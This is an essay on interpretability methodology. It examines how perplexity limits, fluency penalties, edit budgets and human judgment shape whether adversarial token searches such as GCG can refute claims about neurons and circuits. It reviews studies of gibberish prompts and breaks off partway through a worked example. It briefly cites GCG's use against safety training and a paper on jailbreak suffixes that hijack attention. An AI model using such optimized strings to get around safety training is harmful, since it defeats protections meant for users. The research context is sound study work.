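# Naturalness constraints on adversarial inputs to language models, and which mechanism claims they can refute

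## Mechanism claims, optimized inputs and measures of naturalness

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what the internal parts of a neural network compute. Its results for language models are mostly claims that a unit inside the model responds to a certain kind of text, or that a small set of components produces a certain behaviour. Both are mechanism claims. Researchers can test such a claim by adversarial search, in which an optimizer looks for an input on which the model departs from what the claim predicts. Without constraints, the optimizer usually returns strings that nobody would write. Many researchers therefore add a naturalness constraint, a rule that limits which inputs the search may return. The choice of rule can determine whether the search refutes the claim, because the same claim may fail on a string of code fragments but hold on every sentence in a year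 of newspapers.

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide the reverse engineering of a network into breaking it into parts, proposing a role for each part, and checking the proposal. They write that researchers in the field have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions, and they call validation an important area for improvement. They cite Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), who had people describe directions inside BERT, an earlier language model, from the texts that activated each direction most strongly. The descriptions changed dramatically depending on which dataset the texts came from.

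### The parts of a model that claims describe

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on each position separately (Akar, 2026, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*). Both add their output to the vector at each position instead of replacing it. The numbers in these vectors are called activations, and one run of the model over a text is called a forward pass.

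A neuron is a single unit of a multilayer perceptron, and its activation at a given token is one number. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to state claims about them. Researchers often train a sparse autoencoder instead, a small network that represents an activation vector with a few active units from a large dictionary and then reconstructs the vector from them. Each dictionary unit is called a latent and usually gets a human-readable label. The reconstruction loses information, so the label describes part of an approximation of the model's activations. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which inserting a 16-million-latent dictionary into GPT-4 reduced its predictive performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

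Other claims concern circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network whose components supposedly drive the behaviour on some task. To test a circuit, a researcher lets it run normally, overwrites the activations of everything outside it, and compares the output with the full model's.

### Scope

Written out, a mechanism claim has this form:

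$$\text{for every } x \in S:\quad d\big(\text{prediction}(x),\ \text{model}(x)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

S is the scope of the claim, the set of inputs on which it should hold. The function d measures the discrepancy between what the claim predicts and what the model does, and ε is the tolerance. Hadad and colleagues use the same form for circuits, requiring that the circuit's output and the model's output differ by at most a stated amount on every input in a region. A counterexample is an input in S whose discrepancy exceeds ε.

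Suppose someone claims that a neuron's activation stays below 1 on S, the set of English sentences that mention no month. A search then finds a jumble of brackets and Cyrillic fragments that raises the activation to 6. This doesn't refute the claim, because the jumble isn't an English sentence. But if the activation also reaches 4 on "You may leave now", the claim is false, because that sentence is in S.

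If the claim had covered all token sequences that mention no month, both inputs would have refuted it. A counterexample in S also belongs to any set that contains S, so widening S can add refutations but never remove them. Narrowing S can save a claim from refutation, but it also makes the claim weaker. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) gives a physics example in which a detailed model tracks an object's velocity, height and mass, while a coarse model tracks its energy. The coarse model is not a full abstraction of the detailed one if an experimenter may set the mass directly, but it is a valid abstraction if the rules forbid that intervention. The same logic applies here, although the example restricts interventions rather than inputs.

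All this applies to claims about every member of S. Claims about an average over S are different, because adding a million easy inputs to S dilutes the discrepancy on the hard ones. So it matters which of at least four things a researcher means by "this neuron detects months".

A mechanism claim may be about all inputs, meaning every possible sequence of tokens. A single gibberish string on which it fails is then enough to refute it. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, formalize this reading as a worst-case distance, the largest gap between two causal models over all contexts and allowed interventions.

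A mechanism claim may be about typical inputs. Such a claim needs a probability distribution over the input set S, and it bounds an average or a percentile of the discrepancy. Beckers and colleagues define both an expected distance and the probability that the distance reaches some serious level β. A single counterexample refutes neither kind of claim; a critic has to show that bad inputs are common enough, or bad enough, to push the average or percentile past the bound. Beckers and colleagues also defend ignoring rare cases. The ideal gas law refers to gases in equilibrium, and a person who sets a room to 70°F does not have in mind an arrangement that superheats one corner and freezes the rest. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue against ignoring such cases when evaluating circuits. A good average can hide a small class of inputs on which the model's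 behavior depends on components outside the circuit, and an adversary or a training process can find and exploit that class. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since the thermostat argument assumes that nobody is deliberately producing the rare case.

On a third reading, the claim holds for a given sentence and for everything close to it. Agreement on the sentence alone is not enough to show this. In experiments on image models, Hadad and colleagues found that circuits that matched the full model at sampled points stopped matching it under tiny changes to the input. For images, "close" can mean within a small distance of the original pixel values. That definition does not carry over to text. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) names two obstacles, that text is discrete and that a constraint function for it is hard to define. "Close" to a sentence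 therefore has to mean something like a few edits away or a paraphrase.

Finally, the claim may be about inputs people would write. Most short labels on neurons and latents are probably meant this way. This is the hardest scope to define, because no formula determines whether a person would write a given input, so a human or a proxy for one has to judge.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

The best-known optimizer for such searches is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). That paper used it against safety training, but the algorithm works for any score that is differentiable with respect to the input. For the claim about months, the score would be the neuron's activation, with a filter that removes candidates mentioning a month. For a circuit, the score would be the difference between the circuit's output and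 the model's. The search starts from some text, often random tokens, and repeats four steps, which *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) describes clearly.

1. **One-hot gradients.** The program writes each token as a row as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in that token's own entry and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the row by the model's embedding table yields the token's usual vector, so nothing about the computation changes, except that it now has a gradient with respect to every entry. One backward pass estimates, for each position and each vocabulary entry, how much the score would change if that token stood there.
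2. **Candidate swaps.** At each position the program keeps the k tokens with the best estimates. From this pool it draws B candidates at random, each differing from the current text in one token.
3. **Forward passes.** The model runs on all B candidates, which gives their true scores. This step is necessary because the gradient is a straight-line approximation and a token swap is a jump.
4. **Selection.** The best candidate becomes the current text.

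A ten-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000 allow 500,000 single-token swaps. Setting k to 256 reduces the pool to 2,560, and setting B to 64 means the model runs on only 64 of those.

In his thesis, Akar optimized inputs to match a model's internal activations rather than to produce a chosen output. He made the model answer in German by adding a direction to its activations, recorded the activations that resulted, and then used GCG to search for a suffix that would produce the same activations without the edit. The suffixes he found were unreadable, but they reproduced the effect almost perfectly. Tokens alone can therefore push a model into internal states that a researcher first reached by editing its activations.

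GCG normally produces unreadable text because it draws replacement tokens from the whole vocabulary and scores them only on the objective. At most points in a sentence, a few dozen tokens would continue it sensibly and tens of thousands would not, so the highest-scoring token is usually one that doesn't fit. After a few such swaps, no sentence remains for later tokens to fit. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, describe fluent language as a small manifold in the space of prompts, and nothing keeps the optimizer on it. Cardoso and colleagues describe the typical result as a mixture of languages, scripts, punctuation and fragments of words.

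### Perplexity

The usual measure of how ordinary a text looks is perplexity. A reference model, which may or may not be the model under test, reads the text from left to right and assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

The quantity inside the brackets is the cross-entropy, the average surprise per token.

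Suppose a reference model assigns the four tokens in "She drank her tea" probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.25. Their negative logarithms are 2.30, 1.61, 0.69 and 1.39, which average 1.50. The exponential of that average is the perplexity, about 4.5, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing evenly among four or five tokens at each step. Replacing "tea" with "gravel", which has a probability of 0.0001, raises the last term to 9.21, the average to 3.45 and the perplexity to 32. If the last word of a forty-token text changes from one with probability 0.25 to one with probability 0.0001, perplexity rises by only 22 percent.

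The measure also gives a rough idea of how little of the search space is ordinary text. Thompson and colleagues report that twelve-token slices of the Pile, a large text collection, have a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 under the model Pythia-12B, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 40. Choosing evenly among 40 tokens at each of twelve positions gives about 10^19 texts, while a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 10^56 sequences of that length. By this crude count, about one sequence in 10^37 is ordinary, so a search that doesn't favor ordinary text has little chance of ending on it.

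Low perplexity does not guarantee good text. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used GPT-2 to score 2,786 passages from well-edited Wikipedia articles. Repeating the last token of each passage twelve times cut the average perplexity from 412 to 35. A few extreme passages dominate those averages, so the share of passages whose perplexity rose is more informative. Twelve repeats raised perplexity in fewer than one passage in 200, while a single repeat raised it in 70 percent. The reference model gives the first repetition a low probability, but a long run of repetitions becomes highly predictable. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports the same problem with a newer reference model, Llama 3.1 8B. Repetitive, incoherent output could score well, and the perplexity results did not match coherence.

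Natural text can also have high perplexity. In the Wikipedia test, deleting only the final punctuation mark raised average perplexity from 169 to 280, and passages shorter than 25 tokens mostly scored between 100 and 1,000, although their quality was as good as the rest. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) adds that grammatical, coherent text can have high perplexity because its wording is unusual or creative. The effect of length is a particular problem for adversarial search because optimized inputs are often only ten or twelve tokens long, and a perplexity limit taken from full paragraphs would reject much ordinary text of that length.

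### Four families of constraint

*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), a software framework for text optimizers, treats text optimization as minimizing a loss over a feasible set of texts. A naturalness constraint can either shrink the feasible set or add a term to the loss.

Researchers can use perplexity as a limit or as a penalty. A perplexity limit removes every text above a threshold. A fluency penalty subtracts λ times the cross-entropy from the score, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. With λ at 1, for example, a candidate that raises the neuron's activation by 4 and the cross-entropy by 3 still scores higher. When a researcher uses a penalty, readers can therefore infer little about how natural the final input is unless the researcher also reports its perplexity.

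Fluency-constrained proposals apply the constraint earlier, when the search proposes swaps. Cardoso and colleagues describe two versions. In one, the search builds a text by appending tokens sampled from the model's own predictions. In the other, it replaces a token with one that the model predicts at that position. The model predicts each token only from those before it, so the replacement suits the preceding text, but the words after it may no longer make sense.

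An edit budget limits how many tokens the search may insert, delete or replace in a real text (the minimum number of such edits between two texts is their Levenshtein distance). It suits claims about texts close to a given one. In the remaining family, people judge plausibility, meaning whether someone in the relevant setting could have written the text.

These rules disagree on very simple inputs. The table gives each rule's expected verdict on three invented variants of the sentence "The train was late", with an edit budget of one word.

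| Input | Perplexity limit | Fluency-constrained proposals | Budget of one edit | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The train was late late late late late late late late | Passes once the repeats dominate | Can produce it, after one unlikely step | Fails, with seven insertions | Rejects it |
| The train was laet | Probably fails | Rarely produce it | Passes | Accepts it as a slip |
| The train was not late | Passes | Can produce it | Passes | Accepts it, with the opposite meaning |

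Perplexity is an imperfect proxy for human writing. People often write typos such as "laet", so a claim about inputs people would write has to cover them, but a perplexity limit may exclude them from the search. A repeated word can pass the limit and still not refute the claim, because it isn't something people would write. How much of the edit budget a typo uses also depends on the unit. If a tokenizer splits "laet" into two pieces, the typo counts as two token edits instead of one.

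The negation, "The train was not late", passes every column of the table but can still be the wrong test. If the claim is that a latent responds to complaints about delays, it predicts that activation will drop on this sentence. A researcher who assumed that one small edit leaves the meaning unchanged would wrongly record the drop as a counterexample.

### Why a failed search is weaker evidence

A counterexample is valid regardless of how it was found, because anyone with the model can run the input, measure the discrepancy and check that the input belongs to S. If a search finds no counterexample, either S contains none or the optimizer missed it.

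*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) describes a way to tell these apart. The researcher uses brute force to construct test cases known to have solutions, then runs the optimizer on them. If the optimizer misses those solutions, its failures elsewhere are only weak evidence that no solution exists.

The optimizer may well be the reason a search finds only low activations. Thompson and colleagues ran the same search sixty times on one neuron, changing only the random starting text. They used evolutionary prompt optimization, a variant of GCG that tries several fluency penalties in parallel. The highest activation in a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run from the worst start would have found less than a quarter of the activation the best run reached. Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG's gradient estimates were noisy and ranked many helpful swaps poorly, and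 that runs from the same start often ended far apart. Their method, ADAPT, reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4 percent of 486 latents.

GCG is also not the strongest optimizer available. Ben-Tov and Sharif gave fourteen optimizers the same compute to force a chosen output. GCG's average rank was about 4.5, while the best optimizer, a slightly modified GCG, averaged about 3. Forcing an output differs from activating an internal unit, though the ranking largely carried over to a second application. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised search algorithms for forcing random token sequences. The better agent reduced the loss to 2.12 when it started from GCG alone, and to 0.12 when it could build on 33 earlier methods. A researcher who had stopped at 2.12 could easily have mistaken it for the lowest loss possible on that model.

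A negative result is therefore about as strong as the search behind it, and a naturalness constraint usually makes the search harder. The result is firmer if S is small enough to test every input. For example, a researcher can run a small model on all half a million single-token replacements in a ten-token text. Hadad and colleagues go further and use verification software to prove that a circuit stays within tolerance over a whole continuous region, though so far only for image models.

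Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derive a statistical guarantee for claims about typical inputs. They draw n inputs at random from the task distribution, sort the discrepancies, and take a value slightly above the sample percentile of interest. A binomial calculation gives the probability that this value is at least as large as the true percentile. With 1,049 samples, the sixth-largest discrepancy is an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 95 percent confidence. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9 percent confidence takes 31,236 samples and uses a finer margin. These guarantees hold only for the distribution that supplied the samples, and they do not bound the largest discrepancy among the remaining inputs.

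## Unconstrained search: what gibberish prompts do inside a model

A gibberish prompt can't directly refute a claim about ordinary text, but it may be evidence against it. Suppose someone claims that six attention heads recall which city a landmark is in, and a gibberish prompt elicits the right city even with those six heads switched off. If the model uses the same mechanism for gibberish and ordinary questions, the claim probably leaves out some heads, and it is worth searching for an ordinary question that reveals them. If gibberish triggers a different mechanism, the six heads may still fully explain how the model answers ordinary questions.

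### Different activations for similar answers

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, argued for separate mechanisms. They tested factual recall in two small open models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b. Each task covered one relation, such as which continent a place belongs to, and each prompt was a template with a slot for the subject, here the place. The templates were human-written, discrete (five vocabulary tokens found by AutoPrompt, a predecessor of GCG) or continuous (five optimized vectors that need not match any token).

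The optimized templates worked better than the human ones. In OPT-1.3b, accuracy was 28.8 percent with human templates, 46.1 percent with discrete ones and 58.0 percent with continuous ones. But the discrete templates had a perplexity of about 30,000, compared with 400 for the human ones.

In this comparison, a neuron counted as active for a template if its activation was above zero for more than 20 percent of the places, people or things that filled the slot. The overlap of two templates is the number of neurons active for both, divided by the number active for at least one. Templates of the same type overlapped by 33 to 66 percent, and templates of different types by 13 to 26 percent. In OPT-1.3b, human templates that overlapped more also gave the same answer more often (a correlation of 0.60). For pairs of one human and one discrete template, the correlation was 0.13. A simple classifier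 could also identify a template's type from the activations of any single layer, even on relations absent from its training data.

Kervadec and colleagues then looked for neurons that one type of template activated often and the other types rarely, and listed the words that activated each one most. For neurons favored by human templates, these were mostly well-formed words, such as "why" and "noticed". For those favored by discrete templates in the smaller model, many were programming terms, such as "iterator" and "filename". The researchers suggested that the models had accidentally developed a distinct pathway for unnatural input, and that only natural prompts use a truly linguistic circuit.

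The measurements support that suggestion only weakly. Different words activate different neurons even in ordinary text, and among human templates in OPT-1.3b, those with more similar wording tended to activate more of the same neurons (correlation 0.65). Some of the gap between types may therefore come from vocabulary. A readable prompt in an unusual style, such as a telegram or a code comment, would have been a useful comparison. Only four neurons in each model were typical of discrete templates, and the selection rule would probably find some "typical" neurons for any two collections of text. The researchers didn't switch any neurons off, so they could not show that the neurons produced the answers. In the larger model, the types overlapped somewhat more, and the words linked to discrete templates looked more like ordinary language.

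### Gibberish that copies an ordinary prompt

If a gibberish prompt has the same effect as a readable one, a researcher can compare what the model does with each. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, built such pairs. They measured how far the function of an optimized prompt p is from that of an original prompt p* by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the responses each one elicits:

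$$d_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\ln P(d \mid p^*) - \ln P(d \mid p)\big]$$

The program samples 100 responses to the original prompt and averages how much less probable each becomes under the new one. This average estimates the divergence between the two prompts, which is zero only if they produce the same distribution of responses.

For "Name two ways to aerate soil", GCG found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7, so a typical response to the original prompt is about 40 times less probable after the gibberish. GPT-4's guess at the original prompt, based on the 100 responses, was "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" Its divergence was 19.4, which makes a typical response more than 200 million times less probable. The guess probably did badly in part because it omits the request for two ways. Over 100 original prompts, GCG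 reached a lower divergence than GPT-4's guess in 92 percent of cases when it started from that guess, but in only 54 percent when it started from arbitrary tokens.

The researchers then added a fluency penalty to the search, which made the prompts more readable but moved them further from the original's function. The unpenalized search came closer to the original on 70 percent of the prompts and the penalized search on 30 percent. The penalized search must have missed the best prompt available, because the original is fluent and has zero divergence from itself, so it beats the gibberish on both terms of the penalized score. The results therefore don't show that fluency and function conflict. Similarly, a researcher who adds a penalty and finds a smaller departure from a mechanism claim can't conclude that the claim holds better on fluent text, because the search may have missed larger departures.

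A newer study suggests that the cost depends heavily on the search. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, looked for questions q that lead a one-billion-parameter Llama model to a given answer a. They propose minimizing

$$-\ln P(a \mid q) - \ln P(q)$$

The second term is a fluency penalty. The researchers' own method is a sampler that repeatedly replaces, inserts or deletes tokens, accepting each change with a probability that depends on how much it raises or lowers the joint probability of question and answer. On 371 question–answer pairs, GCG without the penalty made the model much more confident of the answer than the real questions did, but its prompts were far less fluent. With the penalty, GCG made the model about as confident as the real questions did, but its prompts were still less fluent than the sampler's. The sampler's prompts were the most fluent of all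 and made the model only slightly less confident than the real questions did. The comparison favors the sampler because it started from a fluent question that a second model had written backwards from the answer, while GCG started from random tokens. The researchers report that the better start greatly helps the other methods too.

The evil twins also worked on other models. With GPT-4 as the judge, Gemini Pro faithfully answered the original request for 75 of 100 twins optimized on the open model Vicuna, and Claude 3 Haiku did so for 36. The twins therefore probably don't depend on a quirk of Vicuna, but their transfer doesn't show that gibberish and ordinary text share a mechanism. A twin that still contains "aerate soil" could transfer because other models were also trained on those words.

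### Order in gibberish prompts

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) used GCG to find 20-token prompts that made LLaMA-2 and Vicuna models write a chosen sentence. On average, only about two of the 20 tokens also occurred in that sentence, and prompts that shared more tokens with it were not significantly more successful. The search still picked up related words. For example, prompts for sentences from Wikipedia often contained "wiki", which never appeared in the sentences themselves.

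By perplexity, the prompts were indistinguishable from random tokens. The logarithm of perplexity averaged 11.73 for gibberish prompts, 11.56 for random strings and 4.10 for natural prompts. Conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain a token is given only the token before it, did separate them:

$$H(Y \mid X) = -\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)}$$

Here p(x, y) is the frequency of the token pair x, y in all the prompts of one type combined. The entropy was 13.08 for gibberish prompts, 13.35 for random strings and 12.06 for natural prompts, so the gibberish was about a fifth of the way from random to natural. Pair counts from short prompts are sparse, so the order of the three values is more informative than their sizes. The natural prompts also shared an opening instruction to repeat a sentence, which lowers their entropy regardless of how orderly natural language is.

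In the last layer of LLaMA-2, gibberish, natural and random prompts formed separate clusters. This is consistent with the model processing gibberish through a distinct pathway, but three kinds of text with different vocabulary and format would probably form clusters anyway. Removing or replacing a single token made more than 70 percent of the successful gibberish prompts fail, so most of the tokens that looked like noise mattered, at least in combination with the rest of the string.

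### How far surviving words explain comprehension

*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for shared content. The researchers rewrote passages as unreadable strings and tested whether models could still answer ordinary questions about the passages.

The search starts with the words of the original passage in random order, with exclamation marks scattered among them. A variant of GCG then changes the string to make two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, more likely to produce the original passage when asked to translate the string back.

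The researchers then tested the strings on five models not used in the search, including Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. SynContextQA has 100 short contexts about invented people and companies, so a model can't answer from memory. SimGSM8K has 100 of the easier school math problems from a larger benchmark. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five models.

| Version of the passage | SynContextQA | SimGSM8K |
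|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Optimized string | 0.80 | 0.54 |

With the optimized strings, the models kept 82.0 percent of their original accuracy on SynContextQA and 61.6 percent on SimGSM8K. The shuffled words that the search started from gave two thirds of the optimized strings' accuracy on SynContextQA and about half on SimGSM8K, and the search added roughly 26 percentage points on each. Surviving words therefore explain much of the result, but random word order and exclamation marks do not explain all of it.

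SynContextQA is especially easy to answer from the words that survive optimization, because some of its questions ask only for a name in the passage and the scoring checks for keywords. Duan and colleagues built SimGSM8K partly to rule this out. But in the math example they print, all twelve distinct words and numbers of the original sentence are still in the optimized string. The search may have helped by moving numbers closer to the things they count, or by surrounding the words with tokens that steer the model in some other way. A control that searched only over orderings of the original words, without adding tokens, would distinguish these explanations.

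The researchers also tested versions that kept only the 30, 50 or 70 percent of tokens with the most influence on the model, sometimes with random tokens added. Llama-3-70B never scored above 28 percent on these versions, compared with 75 percent on the optimized strings. This comparison is of limited use because deleting tokens can make a problem unsolvable. In the printed example, even the 70 percent version is missing the number 14, which is needed to solve the problem. The shuffled passage is a fairer baseline because it keeps every word. The researchers also tried the search without the original tokens and report that it performed much worse.

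They measured the importance of each token in Llama-3-8B by deleting it and recording the change in the final layer at the last position. Tokens from the original passage mostly ranked higher than the added ones, which fits the view that the model filters out noise. The model's internal states for the unreadable passage and the original also became more similar as it processed the question. But the question was the same in both runs, so some convergence would occur whatever the passages contained.

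For the fine-tuning test, the researchers shortened the instructions in LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers. They then replaced the instructions with unreadable versions and left the answers in plain English. Three models trained on this set won an average of 49.7 percent of comparisons against the same models trained on the readable instructions, where 50 percent would mean equal quality. Much of this skill may come from the answers, which were the same in both training sets. On a second benchmark, Gemma-2-9B scored 0.605 with either kind of instruction and 0.582 with none. But Llama-3-70B scored 0.748 with unreadable instructions and 0.631 with none, so it did learn something from the strings.

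Training on unreadable math problems also raised accuracy on new unreadable problems to 31.8 percent, compared with 20.6 percent after training on readable ones. This difference would be hard to explain if models processed both kinds of text in exactly the same way. The extra gain may reflect a skill specific to unreadable strings, perhaps as simple as ignoring code fragments.

*Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024), a later paper involving all three researchers from the OPT study, reached a more moderate view after studying strings that are less obviously explained by surviving words. It searched for ten-token prompts that made a model produce an exact continuation. In Pythia-6.9B, 73 percent of these prompts could lose at least one token without changing the continuation. Some tokens had hundreds of unrelated substitutes, while others had only a few,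 usually related ones, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". The last token was nearly impossible to replace. It usually formed a common word pair with the first word of the continuation, even though most word pairs inside the prompt never occurred in the training data.

Rakotonirina and colleagues found similar results for ordinary prompts. On average, they could delete 61 percent of the tokens and still get the same continuation, and the last token again mattered most. They concluded that gibberish prompts probably exploit general features of how models process text. But this evidence comes from outputs, and two different internal mechanisms could both depend heavily on the last token.

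### Tracing optimized strings through a model

*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) studied evil twins in 17 open models of up to three billion parameters. As in the OPT study, a classifier could tell optimized prompts from natural ones using only a few activations. The same method did little better than chance at telling natural prompts from randomly generated ones, so it seems to have detected something more specific than disorder.

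They then set the most distinctive activations at each layer to zero and checked how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. In most layers, this disrupted natural prompts about as much as optimized ones, whereas removing a pathway for gibberish should mainly disrupt the optimized prompts. The result counts against the simplest version of the distinct-pathway hypothesis, and it is better evidence than overlap because it tests what the model uses. It does not rule out a separate pathway elsewhere. The most distinctive activations may also be large ones that matter to any prompt, and the researchers' comparison, zeroing randomly chosen activations, doesn't control for size.

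The researchers also converted each layer's state into a prediction of the next token and compared the predictions for each pair of prompts. In instruction-tuned models, the predictions started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. The final convergence is unsurprising because the study kept only pairs with similar outputs. The divergence is more informative because it means that a gibberish counterexample to a claim about a middle layer may be weaker evidence about ordinary text than one to a claim about the final layers, although two different states can still pass through the same components.

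Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) report in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* that GCG strings aimed at safety training work mainly through an unusually strong flow of information to the last tokens before the response. Attention also carries information to those positions in ordinary text, so a gibberish prompt may use the same route much more strongly. If so, neither "same mechanism" nor "separate mechanism" describes it well, and a claim about how strongly an attention head acts could fail on gibberish even if a claim about what information the head carries still holds.

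### A test for a shared mechanism

Neither similar outputs nor similar activations are enough to establish that gibberish and ordinary text share a mechanism. Better evidence would be that the named components carry interchangeable information on both kinds of input, and that the answer depends on those components in both cases.

Activation patching can test whether the information is interchangeable. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the method with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The program runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and stores its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt and replaces one activation with the stored one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information about which city to name.

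Suppose a search finds a gibberish prompt that also yields "Paris", and the claim under test names six heads. The test would have three parts:

1. **From gibberish to ordinary text.** Store the outputs of the six heads at the last position of the gibberish prompt and write them into the Colosseum run. The answer should move towards Paris about as far as it does with activations from the Eiffel Tower prompt.
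2. **From ordinary text to gibberish.** Write the heads' outputs from the Colosseum prompt into the gibberish run. The answer should move towards Rome.
3. **Removal.** Overwrite the six heads with uninformative values in both runs. Both should lose "Paris".

The third part matters because the gibberish might supply the six heads with the right information and also lead the model to the answer by another route. The first two parts could then succeed even though the heads are not the whole mechanism.

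The results need controls. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) attributes an effect to a circuit only if it exceeds two baselines: patching the same heads from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different random tokens, and patching an equal number of heads from outside the circuit. For gibberish, the same tokens in shuffled order would be a useful third baseline, since shuffling usually destroys the prompt's effect. If the shuffled string moves the answer to Paris just as well, the patch has probably transferred little more than the presence of a word such as "Eiffel".

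A positive result on one string could be luck, so the effect should also hold on strings that weren't used to design the test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts such transfer among the signs of a real circuit, together with patching that restores the behavior and removal that destroys it. It also warns that patching can put the model into a state it never reaches on its own. The risk is greater here because gibberish already produces unusual activations. A failed patch may therefore mean that the mechanisms differ, or only that the later layers couldn't process the patched state properly.

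Researchers can also first trace which components a string acts through, then compare them with the components ordinary text acts through. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces a token sequence that makes a model continue English text in French. The procedure replaces the sequence with noise, then restores one component at a time to see which ones bring back the French output. Repeating this with a plain request for French would show whether both inputs act through the same components.

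If all three parts succeed and the claim fails on similar gibberish, there is good reason to doubt it for ordinary text, and the next step is to look for a readable counterexample. If the gibberish still yields "Paris" after the six heads are removed but the ordinary prompt no longer does, the claim doesn't hold for every input but may still hold for ordinary ones.

Claims about a single neuron need a different version of the test. A gibberish prompt that strongly activates a "month" neuron involves the same neuron as a sentence about July, so the test has to compare what happens before and after it. If the same earlier components raise the activation in both cases, the label "month" probably leaves out something those components respond to, which ordinary text may also contain. If different components raise it, the gibberish may activate the neuron through an input that ordinary sentences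 rarely or never use.

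## A perplexity penalty applied to one neuron in Pythia-12B

A researcher who wants readable counterexamples can reward readability during the search. Thompson and colleagues did this in January 2024 with Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023. They called their method fluent dreaming, after a technique for image models that alters a picture until it activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. That technique was hard to apply to text. Researchers could optimize the vectors a language model reads, but replacing each vector with the nearest real token could remove much of the activation. Thompson and colleagues therefore extended GCG, which swaps whole tokens. Their method is no longer the strongest available, since Cardoso and colleagues found that plain GCG usually reached higher activations on sparse autoencoder latents in a newer model. But the 2024 paper lists prompts at many levels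 of perplexity, so a reader can apply different perplexity limits to the same search and compare the conclusions.

### The objective and the search

For a prompt t of n tokens, the search maximizes

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (-\ln p_i)$$

Here f(t) is the neuron's activation, though it could be any differentiable quantity. The rest of the expression is the fluency penalty, where λ sets the weight of cross-entropy relative to activation.

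The best penalty strength varies from neuron to neuron, so Thompson and colleagues used eight at once, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. Their algorithm, evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), keeps a population of eight prompts, one for each strength. Each prompt starts as twelve random tokens. In each round, EPO proposes single-token swaps as GCG does, but uses gradients of the whole objective, including the fluency term. It shortlists 512 tokens per position and draws 32 variants of each prompt.

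The model scores all 256 variants, and each slot takes the variant that scores best under that slot's penalty. A variant generated from one slot can therefore fill a different slot, or several at once. Results were substantially worse when the researchers required eight different variants. A full run lasts 300 rounds, scores 76,800 variants and takes about 200 seconds on one graphics card. EPO is identical to GCG when there is a single slot and λ is zero.

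Every 30 rounds, the program draws a random penalty between 0.67 and 6, keeps the one prompt that scores best under it, and discards the other seven. This makes the population worse at first, but within ten rounds it usually has better prompts at every level of fluency than before the restart.

Restarts help because a search that swaps one token at a time easily gets stuck in local optima, and a fluency penalty adds new ones. Suppose a prompt contains a word that the tokenizer splits in two, and replacing it with a different two-token word would raise both activation and fluency. Swapping either token alone produces a nonsense word, which increases the penalty, so the search may never reach the better prompt. *ContextBench* (2025) later addressed part of this problem by having a second model rewrite the less important tokens.

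Pythia-12B was both the model under test and the reference model. Thompson and colleagues noticed that larger reference models produced prompts that people understood better. But the two models must use the same tokenization, because otherwise the gradients of the two terms would refer to different tokens.

### Why a penalty can miss what a limit would find

A prompt is on the Pareto frontier if no other prompt is at least as good on both activation and cross-entropy and better on one of them. Along the frontier, prompts with higher activation also have higher cross-entropy, which means they are less fluent. EPO uses eight penalties to approximate the frontier, but penalties can't reach every point on it.

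Consider three invented prompts, and suppose they make up the whole frontier.

| Prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 6 |

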